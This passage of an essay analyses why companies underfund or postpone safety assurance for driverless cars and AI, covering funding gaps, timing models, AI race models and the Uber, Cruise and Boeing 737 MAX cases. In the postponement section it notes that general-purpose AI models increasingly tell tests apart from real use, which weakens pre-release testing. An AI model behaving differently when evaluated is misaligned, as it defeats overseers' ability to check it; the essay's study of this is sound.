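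The table understates the total because it leaves out ordinary university grants and private company spending. It also doesn't show whether the programmes were adequate. When Topcu and colleagues reported in 2020 that the United States had no national programme, DARPA's was already well under way. But DARPA gave priority to military vehicles, whereas participants in their workshops wanted a network of institutes that would also work on law, education and how people use these machines. Many participants could have expected to receive such money, so their verdict calls for some caution. Five years later, however, a task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the aerospace engineers' professional society, still ranked safety assurance as one of the two most critical research gaps in its field (*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities*, 2025).

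### Why companies pay for too little of it

Neema's briefing, citing RAND, put the cost of proving a fleet's safety through test driving alone at $6 billion. Assured Autonomy's budget over the three years totals about 1 percent of that. If research that cheap could remove even a tenth of the driving, a developer would seem to have good reason to pay for it.

If one company paid for assurance research, its rivals would benefit too. Suppose a new way of testing pedestrian detectors costs £10 million to invent and would save each of five carmakers £4 million. Together they would save £20 million, so the research is worth doing. But a carmaker that paid for it alone would lose £6 million, while the other four would each gain £4 million without paying anything. Each carmaker would therefore rather wait for another to pay.

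A company could keep the method secret, but that would make it less valuable, because regulators and insurers have more reason to trust a test that outsiders can examine, and engineers elsewhere can find mistakes in it. The five carmakers could also share the cost. They would first have to agree on what to test, and each would prefer a test that suits its own sensors.

Customers don't correct the problem, because they can't see assurance. A passenger notices whether the taxi arrives on time and brakes smoothly. Two taxis may seem identical over a hundred trips even if one developer spent three times as much looking for rare faults. Even Waymo's whole fleet has driven too few miles to establish its death rate, so a passenger can't judge safety from experience. A company that spends more on assurance will therefore find it hard to charge more for the ride.

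Shared measurements would help, but they too depend on research that no single company has much reason to fund. Topcu and colleagues consider the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous system a significant bottleneck. They compare requirements to public machine learning datasets, which gave researchers a common target and a way to compare results. If makers had to report results against an agreed requirement, buyers could partly distinguish careful makers from careless ones.

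This explanation is standard economics and fits the table, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Outsiders can't measure it because companies rarely report assurance research separately from the rest of their engineering.

### What companies fund and publish

Companies share some of their assurance research. Waymo has published its release criteria and the methods behind its crash comparisons. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published formulas for the distances a self-driving car should keep from other cars and invited the industry to use them. Companies also contribute staff to joint projects. A Northrop Grumman engineer co-led the AIAA task force, and specialists from Lockheed Martin and the air-taxi company Joby Aviation reviewed its paper.

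Self-interest can explain much of the safety research that developers publish. A developer gains if regulators adopt its way of measuring safety, and Waymo's crash comparisons favour the company. Every developer also stands to lose if a careless rival's crash turns the public against driverless cars. These motives give companies a reason to publish frameworks and good results, but much less reason to release failed tests, raw driving data or the thresholds at which they would refuse to launch.

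Public funders can fill part of the gap by requiring that results be openly available. DARPA intended Assured Autonomy to produce publicly available tools for commercial and military use. York spent much of its first programme on projects at other organisations, and its new centre publishes its guidance for free. Public funders still have to decide when to start funding this research.

### When is the best time to do the research?

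The philosopher Toby Ord and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt both studied this question for existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) first gives a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a problem is, the less anyone knows about what form it will take. A researcher who starts decades ahead may study the wrong danger, or work hard on a problem that later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

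Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Changing the direction of a field is easier before it has built up money and staff. People trained early can use their skills for more years, and early recruits can recruit others. Some research must also be done in stages, one after another, which Ord calls serial depth. He was least sure about this last reason and did not know how many years of warning such work needs.

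Ord therefore advised spending early effort mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most of the direct research until the problem is closer. One early reader objected that people learn things from concrete research that they can't learn from planning, and that a movement which only talks about doing research attracts people who like to talk. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting some early research where it would show which problems were real or bring in serious academics.

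Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that nobody knows when the deadline will fall. If a problem arrives early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra year of work makes more difference. Preparing for an early arrival can therefore be worthwhile even when a late one is much more likely.

He puts this into a formula. Let S be the case where the problem comes soon and L the case where it comes later. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done, r. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/r. Multiply this by the probability p of facing that case and by n, the relevance of work done today, and the value v of extra work on S compared with L is:

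v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)]

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these ratios for advanced AI, with "soon" meaning within twenty years. The median estimates, comparing early arrival with late, were 0.22 for likelihood, 1.5 for how well today's work would suit the case, and 10 for the effect of far less other work being done in time. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates extra effort aimed at the early case was worth about three times as much as effort aimed at the late one.

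His other model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, and it counts only this growth. It uses the work already done on each case instead of the total each will receive, and it leaves out relevance. The median estimates then give 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which favours the later case. He expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models.

The estimates varied so much that the exact figures should be given little weight. Multiplying the lowest answers for the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt himself warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

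Assurance research on driverless cars and drones has diminishing returns, so the first few million pounds spent on a neglected testing problem will probably achieve more than the same sum added to a crowded field. Funders also face an uncertain deadline. In 2014 nobody knew whether a driverless taxi service would open in 2020 or 2040, and if it opened in 2020, only people already working on assurance could help.

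The deadline for assurance research is much softer, though. Work on preventing human extinction has to be finished before the extinction, but a better test for pedestrian detectors, finished four years after the first driverless taxi, still protects everyone who encounters the taxis built afterwards. The delay still allows harm in the meantime and may make it more expensive to change cars already in service. Deployment also helps researchers see what work is needed, since they can study faults that no one had imagined. York's decision to give priority to post-deployment assurance therefore looks reasonable, even if some of the work could have started sooner.

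Another difference is that assurance research can bring deployment forward, whereas both models assume that researchers can't affect the arrival date. DARPA justified Assured Autonomy to its own funders partly by promising that it would let the military deploy learning systems more quickly. A funder who pays for better tests may therefore get both safer products and an earlier deadline, and can't use either model to decide what to do about that.

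Ord's case for training seems especially strong here. Topcu and colleagues doubted that any university course offered the necessary mix of disciplines, and the AIAA task force named the workforce and assurance as the two critical gaps. York's new centre includes a doctoral programme whose first twelve students were due to start in September 2024, with help from a £2 million gift for scholarships. A doctorate takes about four years, so these students will be of most use from about 2028. Training is an example of serial depth, and funding rushed out after a crash can't do much to shorten it.

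### A list that missed deep learning

Nearsightedness is a practical problem too. In 2014 a group of specialists within the engineering society IEEE drew up 26 research challenges in verifying autonomous systems. Signe Redfield of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who helped found the group, reported on its progress in slides for a later talk, *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*. After five years, Redfield wrote, the group had addressed only a fraction of the challenges, and new ones were arriving faster than researchers could solve the old ones.

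Her example of a new one was deep learning, the use of large neural networks that learn from data. The last two of the 28 entries in her slides, which appear to be the additions, are how to verify systems that use deep learning and what part training data should play in testing. By 2014 neural networks had already been winning image-recognition contests for two years, so the specialists missed a technique that was already in use, and looking further ahead would hardly have helped them.

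The list was still useful. One of its older questions is whether engineers can prove, without repeating the whole verification, that a patch has introduced no new faults. Anyone who retrains a driving model faces the same problem. Another, still unsolved, is when there is enough evidence to call a system verified. The questions about describing a system's parts and goals in an explicit model are now the least relevant, because a neural network has no such description to start from.

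Redfield's description of the customers is also out of date. She contrasted university, industrial and military robots, and said that industrial robots are never modified and work in surroundings that vary little. A driverless taxi works on city streets and gets new software throughout its life, so research tailored to her industrial robot would have done little for Waymo.

If a funder had spent £30 million on the original 26 challenges in 2014, some of the money would have gone to methods that do not work on neural networks. It would also have paid to train a few dozen people, some of whom would presumably have switched to neural networks once those became important. DARPA waited until 2017 and designed its programme around learned components. This programme was better targeted, but DARPA expected it to take four years, and the first public driverless service began about three years after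 it started.

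## Why would a company postpone safety work?

A company may leave safety work until after launch even when it knows that the work will then cost several times as much. The decision depends largely on how much a late launch would cost and whether the company expects ever to have to do the work. Weak incentives to fund assurance research can explain why a testing method doesn't exist, but not why a company would postpone a test it already knows how to run.

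### A simple model of postponement

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

A company with a product ready to sell and one piece of safety work left can do that work before or after launch. Doing it before launch costs C and delays the launch, which costs the company a further D in lost sales and a weaker position against rivals. Doing it after launch costs kC, where k is the cost multiplier. The company may never have to pay this, because the fault it would have looked for may not exist, so q is the probability that it will have to pay. Later spending also counts for less than spending today, so the company multiplies it by a discount factor, d. The unchecked product may also hurt someone, and L is the company's expected loss from the resulting compensation, fines and departing customers, in today's money.

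Postponing is cheaper for the company if

dqkC + L < C + D

If C = £10 million, D = £30 million, L = £10 million, k = 5, q = 0.5 and d = 0.9, then doing the work early costs a total of £(10 + 30) million = £40 million. Postponing it costs £(0.9 × 0.5 × 5 × 10 + 10) million = £32.5 million. The company therefore postpones, even though the work itself costs five times as much when done late. The table shows how much each value would have to change, with the others fixed, for the company to do the work early.

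| Quantity | Value in the example | The company works early if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost multiplier, k | 5 | above about 6.7 |
| Loss from a late launch, D | 30 | below 22.5 |
| Probability of having to do the work later, q | 0.5 | above about 0.67 |
| Company's own loss from harm, L | 10 | above 17.5 |

Commercial pressure mostly affects D, the loss from delaying the launch. A company with no rival close behind might lose only 10 from the delay, and would then do the work early for a total of 20. If engineers could run the test during other launch preparations, D would be zero. Early work would then be cheaper, at 10 against 14.5, even if the work itself cost no more to do late (k = 1). So nobody can tell from the multiplier k alone whether a company was foolish to postpone the work.

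Managers are probably most likely to misjudge the probability q, because those who want to launch have a reason to believe the fault is unlikely. If they estimate q at 0.5 but the true figure is 0.9, postponing the safety work costs 50.5, and the company has made a mistake even by its own criteria.

The example also assumes that early work removes all the later costs. If it prevented only half of them, working early would cost 40 + 16.25 = 56.25, and postponing would look even better. This matters for general-purpose AI, where the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A developer that doubts its tests has a reason to improve them, but it could also use those doubts as an excuse to skip testing.

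### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose the unchecked product would also do 20 of harm to outsiders whom the company never compensates. The total cost of postponing the safety work is then 52.5. If a late launch costs society the same 30 that it costs the company, the total cost of doing the work early is still 40. Society would therefore be better off if the company did the work first, but the company still postpones because it ignores the extra 20.

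A delay may cost society much less than it costs the company. If passengers ride with a rival for six months, the rival collects the fares, and society loses only the difference in value between the two services. If rivals gain 25 of the 30 that the company loses from the delay, doing the safety work early costs society 15.

Delay can also cause a larger loss to society than to the company, because the company receives only part of its product's value. Riders may value a trip at more than the fare, and if driverless cars crash less than human drivers, other road users benefit without paying. RAND's case for early release relies on such benefits. In the example, postponing the safety work gives the lower total once society's loss from delay exceeds 42.5.

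The quality of the test affects society's choice too. Early work costs 40 and the later costs are 52.5, so early work is worthwhile for society only if it prevents at least 76 percent of those later costs. Requiring a poor test before launch could therefore cost society more than it saves.

### Races in which cutting corners wins

D depends on what rivals do, although the example treats it as fixed. If every company tests for six months, none of them falls behind. When one skips the test, the others lose more by waiting.

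*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the outcome of this process when n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

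Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that all teams start at the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, since the difference between the two successes is e and the AI works with probability s. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

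se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
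|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When μ is higher, skill matters more relative to risk-taking, so teams gain less by skimping on safety. Lower enmity also weakens the incentive to skimp, and in a market, enmity is low when the runner-up still makes a good profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to firms. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

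Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by postponing safety work, and so does a leading team that knows a rival is close. A team without this information has neither reason.

The teams in this model choose once, and a disaster ends the game. Nobody makes repairs afterwards, so the cost multiplier doesn't apply. The model supports the claim that competition reduces safety work before launch, but not the claim that late work costs more. It also fits a taxi company poorly, because the company can usually correct a fault after a crash and keep operating.

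### Can rivals slow down together?

Companies can also watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. The paper starts from a call by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this chance never falls as the gap widens. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

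The outcome depends on how the disaster rate compares with the growth that a firm gives up by slowing to the speed of safety research. If both firms slow down together, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 in one example, which puts these amounts at 0.5 and 1. When firms base their choices only on their current positions, there are three possibilities:

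- With a disaster rate below 0.5, the firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety research lasts.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable. Each firm prefers restraint if its rival will join in, but races if it expects the other to race.
- Above 1, restraint is stable and all-out racing isn't.

(When the disaster rate rises with the gap, the relevant figure is a constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount.)

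In the middle range, firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants. At a rate of 0.9, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to deter the leader from slowing down alone.

This result gives funders another reason to pay for assurance research. With a constant disaster rate, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the two cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. When safety research moves quickly, a company gives up less by waiting for it. But both firms get this research free in the model, so the model doesn't show how much of it they would fund themselves.

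Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues in finding that knowing a rival's progress helps firms sustain restraint. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Knowledge helps because firms can respond to cheating, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh's repeated model seems closer to reality for companies that release new versions every few months.

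In some models, a greater danger doesn't make companies more cautious. Economists have long argued that a company facing an irreversible decision should often wait, because waiting preserves the option of avoiding a serious mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies how fear of a rival reduces the value of waiting. Suppose that any advanced AI has a 20 percent chance of ruining everyone, and that if one company doesn't deploy it, a rival will. The company faces the same 20 percent risk either way, so its choice depends only on the prize for being first, however large the catastrophe would be. Tan finds that as the possible catastrophe grows, companies deploy at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions.

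Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will continue, while Fudenberg and Koh allow the rival to slow down too. They therefore disagree about whether one company's restraint can reduce the danger at all. With driverless taxis it usually can, since a company that prevents crashes in its own cars avoids most of the losses.

### How much of the haste comes from competition?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the causes of racing. In the paper's scenario, three labs build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. The race starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. It always devotes 5 percent to safety research, so a slower lab reaches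 each level of capability with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, finishing the race earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a prize worth half the industry's value. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

In Gan's main case, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule that maximises their joint profit, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6 percent.

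To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated risk before a lab will accept it. With N labs, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the advantage from arriving a month earlier, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the result is about 8.3 percent a month. Only 0.25 of that is the ordinary cost of waiting for profits, which is all that the common rule has to cover. Another 0.50 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

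| What drives the labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between 75 and 6 percent. Removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent, and the average of the two is 65 percent. The shares differ because each cause multiplies the effect of the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times the safety benefit before it will give up any private advantage, including its place in the contest. When Gan lowers the risk of racing from 75 to 25 percent, the three shares become 69, 20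 and 44 percent.

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any real lab. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5 is therefore the remainder after the other causes are counted. If the risk of racing is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed race.

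The common rule is also extreme, since under it labs would almost stop improving their models for years. If they could delay completion by at most twelve months, the best common rule would lower the risk only to 47 percent. I put more weight on the interaction between the two causes than on any of the percentages.

In this model, labs respond to lower danger by doing more capability research, which offsets part of the benefit of extra safety work. If every lab devoted 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, capability research would rise to 75 percent and the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent.

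### When safety wins customers

Safety work slows a company down in a race, but in an ordinary market it can also make a product cheaper to sell, and competition may then lead companies to do more of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The resulting damage to reputation falls on the agency, not the developer.

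The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over a fee. The businesses can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. More safety data means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns, so a business has a cost per unit of

a + b/nᵝ

where n is the effective amount of safety data, b is the scale of the avoidable accident costs and β is how quickly more data reduces them.

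A business that cuts its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Taking those customers benefits the business but not the industry as a whole, so businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. For example, suppose five businesses do the final training themselves, their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and β is 1. Tsoy's formulas imply that they use about 53 percent more safety data than would maximise industry profit.

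In the same example, they still use about 3 percent less than would be best when the benefit to consumers from cheaper and more plentiful products also counts. Even that comparison leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

The developer has weaker incentives to invest in safety because, in the main version of the model, it bears none of the accident costs and benefits only from the higher fee that a safer system commands. Since the businesses keep part of the gain when they bargain over that fee, the developer may invest too little, even though it and the businesses would all benefit if it invested more. A developer with many customers can still invest a lot, because one improvement raises the fees from all of them. It can even invest so much that the businesses do no additional safety work.

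Competition can reduce total investment in safety in this market, depending on how strong it is. It makes safety more useful for competing with rivals, but it also lowers profits and leaves each company with fewer units on which safety work saves money.

Tsoy studies common, fairly small errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. He also asks how much firms invest in safety, not when, so his result is evidence against the general claim that competition reduces safety work, but not direct evidence against the claim that competition delays it. Still, the contrast with the race models suggests that competition encourages safety when a company itself pays for accidents soon after selling the product, and discourages it when the reward for being early is large and other people bear most of the harm.

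### What makes early work worthwhile

Reputational damage can raise L, the company's own loss from harm. Passengers can't see how carefully a company tested its cars, so its reputation suffers mainly after something goes wrong in public. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers who skip safety precautions may be caught, and those who are caught lose all their customers.

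*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives payoffs for a related game, in which a company facing a careful rival earns 2.4 in a round if it cuts corners and 1.0 if it takes care. If exposure reduced the 2.4 to zero, the probability of exposure would have to exceed about 58 percent for taking care to earn more in that round. Reputation is therefore a weak safeguard if customers punish corner-cutting only occasionally, unless the punishment lasts well beyond one round.

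Liability moves the outsiders' losses onto the company. In the postponement example, L is 10 and the company switches to early safety work once L reaches 17.5, so making it pay for 7.5 of the 20 in outside harm would be enough. Liability stops working when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Tan finds that liability can also end a two-player race, but only if it reaches twice one player's loss from the catastrophe. No court could collect that amount after a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation, so the threat of liability has to deter the players beforehand.

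Business customers can give a company a reason to do safety work before anyone is hurt. If an airline or hospital refuses to buy without a safety case, launching without one has little advantage, because the company loses no sale to that customer by finishing the work first. If such customers made up half of the early sales in the example, D would fall from 30 to 15. The company would then do the work early, because that would cost 25 and postponing it would cost 32.5. This depends on customers knowing what evidence to ask for.

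A company may also do safety work early to avoid a shutdown. A driverless taxi company needs permission to operate, and losing it would mean losing all the future profits it expects. Suppose launching unchecked carries an extra 10 percent risk of losing future profits worth 100. This adds 10 to L, so postponing costs 42.5 and early work becomes cheaper. If the future profits are worth only 50, postponing costs 37.5 and the company still postpones. A company close to failure has less to protect and may have more to gain from an early launch, so financial trouble could lead to postponement even when the danger to the public is unchanged.

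### What anyone has tested

The main test of human behaviour is an online experiment by Domingos and Han, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They paired people and asked each to choose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The race ended at a random point after at least five rounds, and the player in front won a prize of 100. The winner then risked losing everything, and this risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

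Before collecting the data, the researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups. Pham and colleagues reported no clear difference between them, which counts mildly against the theory. A model of how strategies spread through a population had predicted that players at 60 percent would tend to open unsafely, players at 90 percent would open safely, and both would then copy their opponents. The researchers added the 10 percent group later to test a prediction that the differences would be larger at low risk.

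Players' unsafe choices were associated with their opponent's previous choice, their position in the race and their own first move. The link with falling behind fits the idea that a close race makes companies careless. But these findings came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not specify in advance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The participants were also playing online for money, and unlike companies, they did not have to overrule engineers, answer to regulators or risk injuring anyone.

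Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same game. The models behaved very differently from one another, and some could recall the rules but couldn't keep track of the race. These results are useful for studying AI models but are poor evidence of how companies behave.

Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, Tsoy and Gan derive their results from theory or illustrative numbers, without testing them on company records. A proper test would need the dates on which companies planned and ran their safety checks, the dates of their rivals' launches, and a measure of what each company stood to lose by waiting. Data were already scarce in 2019, when *To regulate or not*, an early paper on the game that Domingos and Han adapted, gave the shortage as the reason for using a model.

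## What does the record show about commercial pressure and skipped safety work?

Nobody has yet tested the models of postponement and racing against the kind of company records that accident investigators can often obtain. Investigators read internal emails, interview staff and compare what a company did with what it already knew. Congressional investigators blamed commercial pressure for specific safety decisions at Boeing. The evidence about Uber, Cruise and the AI laboratories is weaker, and much of it comes from journalists or the companies themselves.

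### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard unless braking could prevent the crash altogether, so it left the response to the operator in the driver's seat, who had been streaming a television show on her phone.

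Uber had removed some protections and never set up others:

- Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet.
- Uber switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests because its radar might interfere with Uber's.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The few checks Uber made between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.
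- Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also acted as safety manager.

Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own units, and Volvo's braking was active when road tests resumed nine months after the crash. Uber also knew about jaywalkers. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Yet the software could not treat a pedestrian outside a crosswalk as likely to cross the road. Uber had changed this by September 2018, and in its own simulation of the crash the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Engineers who have studied a crash can tune their software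 to avoid it, however, which makes the simulation weaker evidence.

The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash, but it did not attribute that culture to commercial pressure. Its closest reference to such pressure was Uber's explanation for removing the second operator. Uber called this an operational decision that allowed it to run more test vehicles, and said the tablet had made the logging task simple enough for one person. With a fixed pool of operators, putting one in each car instead of two doubles the number of cars on the road. This suggests that Uber was in a hurry to collect data, although a company with no rivals would also want to save on labour. However, in November 2017 Uber stopped giving passengers rides in its test cars so that it could concentrate on development, which is evidence against commercial pressure.

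Press accounts described a stronger commercial motive. The New York Times reported in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* (2018) that the Arizona team was under pressure to launch a driverless service by the end of the year and to give Uber's new chief executive a smooth ride when he visited in April. The report may well be true, but the NTSB made no such finding.

### Cruise in San Francisco

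Cruise, a driverless taxi company 80 percent owned by General Motors, expanded quickly in 2023. In August, California's utilities regulator allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet in the city, but Cruise kept opening in other cities.

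On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and dragged her 20 feet, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the car had wrongly labelled the crash as a side collision and was trying to pull over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying that the cars were unsafe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

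The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its dealings with regulators, found that nobody had set out to deceive them. Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging in its meetings with officials. According to the engineer Dan Luu's notes on the firm's report, internet problems stopped the video in three meetings, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that leaders had fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision.

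Cruise's wish to protect its reputation, a commercial motive of sorts, explains what it told people after the crash but not why it put cars on the street that could drive off with a person underneath. Neither the law firm nor the Department of Motor Vehicles identified a test that Cruise had dropped to launch sooner. The fault looks like one that a hazard analysis could have found. Any car that moves after a collision might move over the person it has hit, so engineers could have asked what the software would do if it lost track of that person. Cruise's development records would be needed to establish whether anyone there asked this and what answer they got.

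The claim that Cruise expanded too fast comes mainly from the press. The New York Times, in *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly.* (2023), reported that company insiders blamed a culture, led by chief executive Kyle Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety. They spoke after the crash, when people at Cruise had reason to blame someone else.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and an increasingly competitive market. Those reasons would apply to any company that had fallen behind, whatever the cause, so GM's exit does not prove that haste ruined Cruise, although it is sometimes taken as proof. Losing its permits clearly hurt the company, however.

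### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a piloted airliner, so it is only roughly comparable to a driverless car, but it had a flight control system called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. The system relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

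The fullest evidence of commercial pressure is in the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Committee staff received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. They concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule at the expense of safety. Much of that pressure came from a sales promise that pilots of the previous 737 could fly the new one without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money.

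The committee documented several decisions with a commercial reason behind them. They differ a good deal in how closely they connect to the crashes.

| Boeing's decision | Evidence of a commercial reason | Connection to the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 2,000 hours of regression testing on the plane's electronics (2012) | An internal presentation on lowering costs | Unclear, because nobody has shown that these tests would have exposed the MCAS fault |
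| Describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system (2013) | An email summarising a meeting, which warned of a greater "certification and training impact" | Close, because the plan was meant to avoid closer official review of MCAS |
| Leave out synthetic airspeed, a backup calculation of the plane's speed (from 2013) | Emails about simulator training, and an engineer's later complaint about cost | Possible, because it might have helped one crew to recognise the failed sensor |
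| Discourage airlines from requiring simulator training (2017) | Emails and instant messages from Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, including a boast in one message about the money he saved the company | Plausible, but Boeing hadn't told pilots that MCAS existed, so training might not have covered it |

(Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change, to check that the change hasn't broken something else.)

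The 2013 email is the best evidence in any of these cases because it recorded the reason for a decision at the time, years before the first crash. Boeing also knew something about the danger. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance is based on the assumption that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

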